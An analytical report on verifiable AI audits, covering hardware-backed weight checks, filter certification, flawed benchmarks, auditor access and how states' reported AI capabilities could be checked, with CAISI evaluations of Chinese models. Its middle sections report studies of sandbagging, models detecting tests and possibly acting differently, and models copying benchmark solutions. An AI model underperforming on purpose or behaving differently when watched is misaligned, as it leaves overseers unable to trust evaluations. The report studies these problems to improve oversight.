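A cooperative developer could answer proof-based challenges, though these still require a lot of computation for large models. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes AFTune, a system that needs less computation and combines re-execution with a TEE. The provider runs the model on its ordinary processors. It divides the model's layers into blocks, hashes the values that pass from one block to the next, and sends the hashes to the customer. The customer later picks some blocks at random,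 and a TEE at the provider reruns only those. The TEE doesn't need to hold the whole model, and the weights stay secret.

If the provider ran a different model, the values from almost any block should not match the audited weights, so checking one block per answer is enough. By the detection formula for random samples, a customer would need to check 299 answers to have a 95% chance of catching a provider that used a different model for 1% of its answers.

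AFTune also covers fine-tuning. Many businesses pay a provider to train a model further on their own data, so the result is no longer the model the auditor tested. AFTune can show that the new model started from weights with the audited hash and that the provider used the agreed data. Recording this evidence made fine-tuning 11–36% slower for two language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

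The chance of detection depends on how much the provider changes. If the provider replaced the whole model in a single training step, a customer who checked 20% of the blocks would detect the change 87% or 98% of the time, depending on block size. If the provider altered a tenth of the parameters, checking half of the blocks would detect the change only 50–75% of the time.

Rounding is a harder problem. Jin and colleagues found that with the common 16-bit format bfloat16, ordinary rounding differences during inference were large enough to hide deliberate tampering. They recommend at least 32-bit numbers, which use twice as much memory. They think a provider would struggle to work out how to hide tampering this way in the time it takes to answer a customer, but don't treat this as a guarantee. The system also assumes that nobody has broken the TEE.

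The audit's result would not carry over to the new model even if the fine-tuning were perfectly recorded. Ansari cites research showing that fine-tuning can disable a model's safety guardrails. A business that trained Model A on its own chemistry papers would know where its model came from, but not whether it still scored 12%.

### A safety filter that changes every week

Whether a deployed system is still the audited one depends on what the auditor reported. Suppose Model A's weights stay the same for a year, but the developer updates the safety filter every week. The auditor found that Model A scored 12% with the filter off, and that the filter blocked 950 of 1,000 dangerous requests. Updating the filter doesn't affect the first result, but the second describes a version of the filter that the developer replaced within a week.

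One option is to certify only the weights. They change less often than the rest of the system, a single hash identifies them, and testing them with the filter off indicates what an attacker could do after getting past it. The developer could also fix a weak filter the same day without losing the certificate. However, users deal with the whole product, and its performance depends on more than the weights. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 ranged from 17.5% to 99.9% depending on the harness and reasoning effort. A developer could also switch the filter off and keep the certificate.

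Certifying the whole pipeline, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* proposes, would expose that immediately. But it would also flag a spelling correction in the system prompt in the same way. At Brundage and colleagues' estimate of $300,000 to $600,000 for a limited audit, a new audit every week would cost about $16 million to $31 million a year, and each would take longer than the week it was valid for. The developer would have a reason to delay urgent fixes. If it didn't delay them, users would see a warning almost every week and soon learn to ignore it.

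The third option is to certify a permitted range of changes. The auditor could allow any new filter that passes a fixed test, which a TEE would run automatically before each release. The registry would then list the hashes of the weights and the current filter, along with the filter's latest test result. Users would get a warning only if the weights changed or the filter failed the test.

The range has to be measured from the version that the auditor tested. If each week's filter could be one percentage point worse than the last, a filter that blocked 95% of dangerous requests could end up blocking only 43% within a year without breaking the rule. Each test also needs new secret requests, because a developer could otherwise tune the filter to the old ones, and it needs enough of them to detect small drops. With 1,000 requests and a true rate of 95%, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage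 points, so a single test could easily miss a drop of one point.

A wide range also lets more cheating go undetected. When *API-TAIL* removed the adjustment for temperature, its limit had to be loose enough to cover every temperature an honest provider might use. Detection of a 10% substitution then fell to zero in three of its four main tests.

For a product like Model A, a permitted range is probably the best of the three, provided the weights keep their own hash and the auditor sets the range before seeing any changes. A range suits changes that a short automatic test can measure, such as a new filter or a reworded system prompt. If the developer gives Model A a search tool or long-term memory, the old test may not cover what the model can now do, and the system needs a new audit even though its weights are the same.

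## When an accurate result still misleads

Suppose a proof has removed all doubt about how Model A got its score. The committed weights answered 60 of the 500 chemistry questions correctly, the auditor fixed the harness and the number of runs in advance, and the public uses the same weights. The developer then tells a regulator that Model A cannot help anyone make a chemical weapon.

The score is accurate, because the test really produced it. It is valid only if it also supports the conclusion that people draw from it, and a proof of the computation cannot show that. To get from 12% to the developer's claim, the regulator has to accept five more premises:

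- The test measures the ability that matters.
- The questions and the answer key are sound.
- The model did its best.
- The tester drew out everything the model can do.
- No later tool or training will add to what it can do.

There are reasons to doubt each of them.

### What a chemistry test measures

Several developers use WMDP-Chem, a public multiple-choice test of hazardous chemistry knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which a developer published about its own model, cautions that the test measures only relevant knowledge and that a higher score does not by itself demonstrate the ability to develop or deploy a chemical weapon.

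*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) draws a more worrying conclusion from this kind of test. All the leading models it examined scored significantly above human experts, and it concluded that they could effectively lower the barriers for people seeking chemical weapons. The Beam report's reading fits the test better, since picking the right option from a list is very different from guiding a novice through a difficult procedure. But the same difference makes a low score less reassuring, because a model that recalls few facts might still help somebody make a plan or find out why an experiment failed.

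A more direct approach is to measure uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using the model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) divides the measurement of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift into who the participants are, which threats the study covers, and whether access to the model significantly improves participants' plans compared with public tools. Experts mark the plans without knowing which group wrote them. Amazon's *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) supplements the 408 questions of WMDP-Chem with uplift studies.

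Uplift studies come closer to answering the regulator's question, but they are harder to verify. A cryptographic proof cannot confirm that the participants were novices or that the experts marked their plans accurately. Even a plan that is good on paper may fail in a laboratory.

### Flawed questions

Even a well-chosen benchmark can contain flawed problems. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, with automatic tests that check the model's code. OpenAI published it in 2024 after three experts had independently reviewed each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examines 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests required details that the problem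 didn't mention. One problem's tests required a function with a particular name, so a working solution that used another name would fail.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are flawed. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, so the flawed problems may account for much of the models' apparent remaining weakness.

High scores were also unreliable, because every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible.

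OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some of the tests used to check the code reject correct solutions, while others accept incomplete ones. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the top model must have passed a fair number of broken ones.

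Reviewers may disagree about which benchmark tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro, while experienced engineers counted 249. A post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes an outsider's audit of the whole set, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

If 150 of Model A's 500 questions had faulty answer keys that no correct answer could match, its 60 correct answers would be 17% of the 350 usable questions. A proof would still confirm the reported 12%, and a developer that wants a low score has little reason to look for the faults. Chemistry questions written by specialists may have fewer faults than tasks collected from software projects, but SWE-bench Verified had faulty tasks even after three experts reviewed each one.

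### Whether the model did its best

A model can also get a low score by sandbagging. The developer may have trained it to underperform, or the model may hold back because it can tell tests from ordinary use and has learned to treat them differently.

Many models can tell tests from real use, at least when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

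Li and colleagues did not study whether models act on what they recognise, and the evidence on that is mixed:

- In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test that includes robot control, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, compared with 39% of the others. But the researchers found no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, a model suspected that it was in a simulated test where the right answer might be to refuse, and carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.
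- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which changing a model's awareness of being tested shifted its behaviour, by amounts and in directions that varied between models. It also cites another in which adding or removing written remarks about being tested had at most small effects on answers.
- *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes training that reduced covert misbehaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the test.

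The *SayDo* difference could have an innocent explanation, since an obviously dangerous request may make a model both suspect a test and refuse. Most of this research also concerns safe behaviour rather than knowledge, so it gives an auditor reason to check whether a model would hide what it knows about chemistry, but does not show that it would.

It is difficult to check whether a model is underperforming on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute in which one team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. Another team had to identify those two. After 160 person-hours of reading answers, trying prompts and examining the models' inner workings, the second team had classified only one model correctly and had wrongly flagged all three normal models. They classified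 two of the five correctly after they were given another 80 hours and allowed to train the models.

Training was still the most useful method. Training on a single correct worked example from the same test restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. However, an auditor who wants to know what Model A can do doesn't need to prove deceit, and can train a copy on a few worked examples, test the copy, and report both scores. To keep this verifiable, the original weights, the examples and the training could all go through the same secure hardware as the test.

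Taylor and colleagues caution that the sandbagging models in their exercise may have been easier to restore to full performance than models that sandbag without being made to. They also could not estimate how often the method would work, because the exercise had so few models and all the sandbaggers were built from the same base model.

### What the tester failed to draw out

An honest model can still score poorly if the tester uses it badly. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3's public games almost tripled when OpenAI changed two settings. A fixed harness only ensures that everyone knows which settings the auditor used.

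*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) studies how models perform when given more computation at test time, through larger token budgets, condensed records of earlier work and repeated submissions. It describes its results as a conservative lower bound because it used one simple harness and left out more elaborate search methods. Results from an audit that used less computation would be even weaker evidence of the model's limit.

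A model's accuracy on a single attempt can understate what it achieves over several. If Model A had an independent 12% chance of answering a given question correctly on each attempt, the chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts would be about 72% (1 − 0.88^10). The chance would be lower if the model kept making the same mistake. Repeated attempts would help only a user who could recognise the correct answer. A programmer can often check an answer by running the code, but a novice chemist might have no safe way to check.

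*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that calls for testers to fine-tune a model or use the prompts and tools that bring out the most in it, with resources matched to those of the people who might misuse it. This is a sensible standard, but the auditor has to estimate what resources those people, such as a criminal group, would have. That estimate is a judgement, and a proof can only confirm that the auditor used the agreed amount.

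The result also becomes less informative as the technology around the model improves. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) notes that a model might later use newer models as tools, and that models sometimes have capabilities nobody has noticed. If a company releases a much better chemistry database next year, Model A could become more useful to a poisoner even though its hash stays the same. A developer that runs Model A on its own servers could restrict access or repeat the test, but if it had published the weights, anyone could keep a copy and train it further.

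### Why high and low scores prove different things

These doubts do not affect high and low scores equally. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds.

If Model A had verifiably answered 450 of the 500 questions correctly, it would have shown that it can answer them. It could not have done so by failing to try, and a better harness or a later tool would not take the ability away. The 60 correct answers likewise prove that the model can answer at least those 60 questions. The other 440 results show only that this attempt, with these prompts and this budget, did not produce an answer that the grader accepted, so the model may still be able to answer some of those questions.

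A verified high score proves an ability only if the test measures that ability and the questions are sound. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. Those models had shown that they could find an existing solution, but not that they could write one. Inferring an ability from a high score depends on only these two premises, while the claim that Model A cannot help depends on all five.

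Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations should not be the main way of making sure that AI systems are safe, but a low score is still useful. If several skilled teams with ample budgets, including one that was free to retrain the model, all failed to get Model A above 15%, a regulator would have good reason to think that an amateur with a laptop would fail too. The regulator could also set its limit well below the level it considers dangerous, to allow for abilities the testers missed. No test can prove that Model A cannot help anyone, because a low score only supports a claim about people with up to a certain amount of skill, money and time.

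### How much access, data and compute an auditor needs

A low score is stronger evidence when the auditor can do more with the model. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor needs at least black-box access, the ability to send the system inputs of their choice and see the outputs. They say this is not always enough. For example, black-box tests cannot reveal what a developer intended.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much further access helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks as auditors on three tasks and varied each auditor's size, the number of examples it had, and how much of the audited model it could access. For the last two tasks in the table, the score is the chance that the auditor rates a randomly chosen dishonest case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one.

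| Task | Audited models | What helped | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger auditor | More queries usually reduced the average error by 0.04–0.10, more access by only 0.01–0.03 |
| Detecting when a developer passes off the answer to one input as the answer to another | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to internal values | 0.50 from the predictions alone, rising by about 0.19 on average with full access |
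| Detecting lies by language models | Four models with 24–72 billion parameters | Access to one internal layer | 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no internal layers, 0.92 with 100 examples and one layer, 0.98 with 3,000 examples and one layer |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that the three resources can partly replace one another, so a developer that refuses deep access might offer more queries instead. This worked poorly for detecting substituted answers, where no amount of data made up for seeing only the predictions. More resources also helped less with unfamiliar cases. With full access and the most data, the lie detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on new kinds. Extra data or access sometimes made them worse.

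The study does not show how many questions or how much access would be enough for the auditor of Model A, because none of its three tasks measures a dangerous capability. It also uses "compute" to mean the size of the auditor's own network, while most of the compute needed to draw out a large model's abilities goes to running and retraining the model itself. The study's clearest lesson is that rules on auditors' access should depend on what the audit is for.

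Black-box access has a more basic weakness if the model can change in response to the audit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers an auditor who wants to know whether an online platform favours one group over another. The auditor sends some inputs and records the decisions. The platform may then switch to any model that gives the same answers to those inputs, so repeating them would not reveal the change.

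The quantity of interest is the share of favourable decisions in one group minus the share in the other, which can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. If the platform's models are flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, the range of values still possible after the audit has a width of:

2 − (share of the first group tested + share of the second group tested)

Testing 10% of each group narrows the range from its maximum width of 2 to 1.8. It doesn't matter which inputs the auditor picks within each group, because the auditor can't infer the model's answer to one input from its answers to others. Godinot and colleagues therefore prove that no strategy for choosing inputs can do better than random sampling against such models.

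In their experiments on data about exam results, reoffending and incomes, a platform could usually choose the type of model that was hardest to audit and lose less than 1% in accuracy. The models were small classifiers for tabular data, and the formula describes the worst case, so the figures don't apply directly to language models.

Godinot and colleagues recommend giving regulators more than black-box access, or requiring platforms to supply certificates that are easy to check. Model A's developer could not make this kind of switch if it had to commit to the weights before seeing the questions and later provide evidence that users get the same weights. If the auditor also drew the 500 questions at random from a larger collection, the 12% would be a fair estimate for the whole collection. It would still be weak evidence about subjects that the collection leaves out.

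### Do proofs give weak tests too much authority?

One objection to verifiable audits is that they could make accurate results more misleading. Few readers can follow a cryptographic proof, but many will notice the word "proved" and may conclude that the model has been proved safe, when the proof only shows that the score is accurate. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* already listed excessive trust in evaluations as a hazard in 2023, when developers' reports came with no proofs.

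As a rough illustration, suppose a regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that Model A's score is accurate, and a 90% chance that each of the five premises holds, independently of the others. The chance that the whole argument holds is 0.8 × 0.9^5, or about 47%. A perfect proof of the score raises that to 59%, which is a worthwhile improvement. But a regulator who then treats the conclusion as certain overestimates its probability by 41 percentage points, which is more than the 12 points the proof added.

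Proofs could also influence which tests developers choose. Proofs work best for tests with short answers and a fixed answer key, and worst for tests that involve long tasks or human judgement. If regulators reward verified results, developers may run a multiple-choice test whose result they can prove instead of an uplift study that would be more informative to the regulator.

People can argue productively about what a result means only once they agree on what happened. While the score is in doubt, a critic can dismiss it as invented, and the developer can dismiss the critic's analysis as a misunderstanding of the test. Once the model, questions, harness and score are established, the critic can point to a particular question and explain why it is bad. For example, OpenAI and an outsider could both audit the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and publish their findings, and OpenAI changed its advice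 within months of giving it.

But those critics could read the questions, whereas Model A's are secret, and a proof that reveals only the score and some hashes leaves critics almost nothing to examine. The reply therefore holds only if somebody other than the developer and the auditor can inspect the test. A regulator could appoint chemists to review the questions and a sample of the answers in confidence and sign their opinion, including any disagreements. The auditor could also publish questions once they are too old to reuse, and readers could check them against the original commitment to confirm that they were the ones used in the test.

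The objection is a good reason for auditors to word their results carefully and for regulators to be careful about which tests they reward, but scores should still be checked. Readers can make the same leap from an unverified 12% to "Model A is safe", and the 12% may also be false. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a test's results together with a measure of how easily models recognise the test. For Model A, the auditor could also state how much time and money went into drawing out its abilities, whether anyone retrained it, and what the chemists thought of the questions. The certificate itself should state only that these weights, in this harness, gave 60 answers that matched the key.

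## What a verified audit shows about a state's reported AI capabilities

Bucknall and colleagues suggest that methods for verifiable audits could also build trust in what a state reports about the capabilities of its own AI systems. They don't specify whose trust they mean, and the state's citizens, allies and rivals would each read such a report differently.

Citizens mostly want to know whether their government's AI systems are safe and worth the money. Few would check a cryptographic proof themselves, but a university or newspaper could do it for them. Citizens would then depend less on the government's word.

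Allies can often get better evidence than a published proof, for example by testing models together, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute have done. A verified score could help an ally decide whether to rely on a partner's system or build its own, but it would be one piece of evidence among several.

Rivals have the most to gain from a check that requires no trust, because they would otherwise dismiss the report. Bucknall and colleagues note that rivals sometimes cooperate to reduce uncertainty and the risk of unintended escalation, and a believable report could help with both. But rivals are also the most likely to suspect that the report leaves something out.

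### Why a state might misreport

A state may overstate its AI capabilities to deter an attack. Brundage acknowledges in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that a military may see value in making an AI system look more threatening. A government may also overstate its capabilities to attract investors and researchers, or to convince its citizens that expensive projects have succeeded.

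States have equally good reasons to understate their capabilities. A state may want to avoid alarming a rival, stay under a limit in an agreement, or keep an advantage secret until it needs it. Looking strong can also bring penalties. In a November report, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) argued that much of China's "apparent progress" in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and recommended penalizing whoever extracts them illicitly.

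A verified audit would expose some false reports but not others.

| False report | Would a verified audit expose it? |
|---|---|
| A state claims 90% for a model that scores 30% | Yes, because it cannot produce a valid proof of 90% |
| A state claims a score for a model that doesn't exist | Yes, because it has no weights to commit to |
| A state reports 12% for a model that scores 30% in the agreed harness | Yes |
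| A state reports 12% for a weak model and hides a stronger one | No |
| A state trains its model to fail the test | No |
| A state trains its model on the test questions to get a high score | Only if someone also checks the training data or uses new questions |
| A state presents a copy of another country's model as its own work | No, because the proof doesn't show who trained the weights |

Audits are better at exposing states that overstate their AI capabilities than states that understate them, since a state can prove a score of 12% by picking a weak model. A state can therefore use a verified audit fairly easily to deter others, but it needs other evidence too if it wants to reassure them. Whether the model was copied matters for prestige but hardly at all for deterrence, since a copied model can do whatever the original can.

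Even a genuine score only partly measures what a state can do with AI. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the American think tank CNAS, says that leading Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and the planning of military operations, but that energy use and delays have prevented their wide deployment. A state with a slightly weaker model but far more computing power could be more capable than a state with a better model.

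### What a proof of 12% tells a rival

Suppose State A declares that its strongest model scores 12% on the 500 chemistry questions, and supplies a valid proof. After checking the proof, State B knows that State A has a model with a particular hash and that this model gave 60 correct answers in the agreed harness, but it still does not know whether State A has a stronger model.

If s(m) is the score of a model m, State A has declared that:

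the highest s(m) among all its models = 12%

But the proof covers only one model, so State B can conclude only that:

the highest s(m) among all its models ≥ 12%

The proof establishes a lower limit on State A's capabilities, but State B wanted an upper limit. The proof would be just as valid if State A also had a model that scored 70%.

Suppose State B thought there was a 40% chance that State A was hiding a stronger model. The proof gives State B no reason to change that estimate, because State A could have produced the same proof whether or not it had a hidden model. To change the estimate, State B would need evidence that a state with a hidden model would find hard to produce.

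Nuclear inspectors deal with the same difficulty by asking whether a declaration is correct, meaning that its contents are true, and complete, meaning that nothing that should be in it is missing. Suppose State A declares three models, each with a verified score, and the highest score is 12%. All three entries can be correct while a fourth model is missing, so 12% is guaranteed to be the best State A can do only if the list is complete.

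### How nuclear inspectors look for what is missing

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear technology to weapons. It learned in Iraq how important it is to check that a state has declared everything. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were checking the material it had declared.

The agency now draws on three streams of information, which Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes:

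- what the state itself reports
- what the agency collects through inspections and other fieldwork
- everything else, including news reports, scientific papers, commercial announcements and information that other states volunteer.

Analysts compare the three streams and reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. Krawec attributes the system's success to this cross-checking, because a state that lies in its declaration also has to keep the truth out of the other two.

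In the earlier example, State B estimated a 40% chance that there was a hidden model. Suppose an inspection has a 70% chance of finding such a model if there is one. If the inspection finds nothing, State B's estimate should fall to about 17% (0.4 × 0.3, divided by 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6). If a separate search of public sources, with a 50% chance of finding signs of the model, also finds nothing, the estimate should fall to about 9%. It would fall less if the two searches were likely to miss the same things, such as a military site that nobody outside the army knew about.

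Krawec examined 24 of the IAEA's tools and considered what equivalents for AI might look like. She thinks a public database of open sources is the most practical in the short term. The IAEA's version collects items automatically, updates twice a day, and tags each item by country and facility. Analysts then confirm or discard the entries for their assigned countries. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without any state's consent, though Krawec accepts that its coverage would be incomplete. She ranks voluntary reporting by developers second because it depends on their goodwill.

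Nuclear material accounting is the IAEA tool that bears most directly on completeness, and the hardest to copy. Each nuclear facility must submit a list of all its nuclear material, including the type, quantity, form and location of each item. The agency compares the lists with what inspectors measure. Suppose a plant started the year with 100 kg of uranium, received 20 kg and shipped 30 kg. It should have 90 kg left, so if inspectors find 85 kg, someone has to explain the missing 5 kg.

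The same arithmetic doesn't work for AI models, because a state can copy a model's weights onto a hard drive and still have the original. A count of declared models won't reveal the copy. Chips are more like uranium, since a state has to make or buy each one. Krawec therefore suggests a confidential inventory of the chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems in each data centre. She considers this feasible only in the longer term, because it requires an international body with the power to demand the lists.

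Even a perfect inventory would show only where State A's chips were. State B would also need to know what the chips had been computing, since State A could train a hidden model on chips it had declared for something else. Brundage still considers control over computing power essential. Without it, he argues, rivals will be suspicious of large organisations even when some of their projects turn out to be benign.

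### Reports on secret and published models

How far outsiders can check a reported score depends largely on whether the weights are public and on who is reporting.

| Report | How outsiders can check the score | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A self-report on a secret model | With a cryptographic proof, secure hardware or similar evidence | Whether there is a stronger secret model |
| A self-report on published weights | By downloading the weights and repeating the test | Whether the developer kept a stronger version |
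| One state's report on another's models | By repeating the test, if the weights and questions are public | Whether the evaluator chose favourable tests, and whether the other state has unpublished models |

Governments already test secret models, but the evidence rarely reaches anyone else. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, and that its agreements also support testing in classified settings. The American government may learn a great deal about American models from these tests, but a Chinese official would have only the public statements to judge what those models could do.

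Published weights make a model's reported results much easier to check. On 16 June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the agency downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers, and reproduced the scores Z.ai had reported on two tests, one in graduate-level science and one in mathematics. This let an agency of a rival government confirm the company's figures without using cryptography or having to trust the company.

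CAISI did not confirm Z.ai's broader claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Both findings can be right, because Z.ai based its claim on standard coding benchmarks.

Published weights can also understate what a developer has. In October 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) before releasing the weights. The precaution was sensible, but it means the company had a more capable version at some point. Testing only the published weights would show what the public could do with the model, but not what Moonshot or its government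 could do. Moonshot also announced its test scores on 24 October but promised the weights only by 4 November, and Maier points out that nobody outside the company could check the scores in the meantime.

These reports all come from companies. A government that made a formal declaration about its military models would be much less likely to publish the weights.

### What CAISI found when it tested Chinese models

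CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are the clearest examples of one state reporting on another's AI. The agency is part of the US Department of Commerce and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

In an evaluation published in May 2026, CAISI called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested. The evaluation found that DeepSeek V4 trailed the US frontier by eight months, according to Digital Watch. In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and its hacking abilities to those of Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

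CAISI uses item response theory to combine the results of many tests. This method, which comes from school examinations, accounts for which questions a model gets right as well as how many. On CAISI's scale, a model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the lower-scoring model has an even chance, the higher-scoring one has odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance.

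The combined figure hides large differences between tests. The table gives some of the scores from the GLM-5.2 assessment.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7% | 43.8% | 78.0% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking challenges) | 39.3% | 32%, estimated from part of the test | 70.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3% | 73.6% | 81.0% |
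| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4% | 90.4% | 95.5% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |

The latest of the three evaluations, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only hacking. UK AISI and CAISI published it on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model, and updated it on 12 August.

One test was a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

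The other test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in software from Google's Chrome browser. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

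### Criticism of CAISI's results

One complaint is that outsiders cannot reproduce the results. takoekino.pro's *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026) reports that two of the nine tests in the DeepSeek evaluation were private and that the gap was largest on those two. The scores in the GLM-5.2 assessment only partly support this. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 34 points on PortBench, which is private, but by only 3 to 7 points on the public software, science and mathematics tests in the table. However, it also led by about 38 points on the hacking challenges, which that assessment describes as public, so the use of private tests cannot explain all of the large gaps.

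Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which develops tests with CAISI, argues in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that governments need questions that models have never seen, which is the usual reason for keeping test questions secret. A private test may therefore measure capabilities better but be harder to check. CAISI could reduce this problem by publishing a hash of the PortBench tasks now and the tasks themselves once it stops using them.

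The American models' scores are harder to check than the Chinese models' scores. A laboratory in Beijing could run GLM-5.2 on the public tests itself, but it couldn't do this with the American models as CAISI tested them, because their weights are secret and CAISI switched off some safeguards that are on in the versions customers get. The assessment of Kimi K3 also doesn't name the American models. Their average on ExploitBench was 76.2%, while the best American model in the GLM-5.2 assessment, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 57.2%. The difference may come from newer models or a different harness. GLM-5.2's score also differs between the two assessments (21.4% and 24%), which suggests that something about the test changed.

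UK AISI and CAISI also report that their Kimi K3 results are preliminary and that they could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Their overall estimate of its hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models. According to Huxiu, CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major release. The GLM-5.2 assessment took about three weeks and covers far more than the one on Kimi K3, so a 72-hour deadline would probably produce even less reliable results.

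Critics also question CAISI's motives. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says the agency probably has a political agenda, and contrasts its finding of a widening gap with an index from Artificial Analysis, on which the gap has stayed roughly constant. An evaluator's choice of tests can also reflect its priorities. In an earlier evaluation of the model Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI scored models on how closely they followed Chinese Communist Party talking points, a test that a Chinese agency would probably not have chosen.

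But several details of the GLM-5.2 assessment count against the suspicion that CAISI simply wanted a low score. CAISI used the settings Z.ai recommended, and for mathematics it used Z.ai's own prompt, which raised the scores by 5–10%. It also reported that none of the publicly available attacks it tried could hijack GLM-5.2 when working as an agent.

### Whether other measurements agree

Other organisations have estimated how far Chinese models are behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* gives DeepSeek's own estimate, and *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, gives the British institute's. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives figures from the non-profit Mozilla and the research group Epoch AI.

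| Who made the estimate | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, spring 2026 | Its V4 model with the leading models | 3–6 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with leading American models | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Chinese developers with American ones | About 4 months in some cases, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models with the leading models | 3–6 months |
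| Epoch AI, autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 months |

All five estimates place the Chinese or open-weight models behind, including the one from a Chinese company with a commercial reason to claim otherwise, so it is unlikely that CAISI invented the gap. The estimates of its size differ, partly because they cover different models, months and abilities. They come from other tests, so none repeats CAISI's evaluation. The choice of tests also affects the measured gap. Tom's Hardware notes that Artificial Analysis recently changed its method, and that Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the tests it added.

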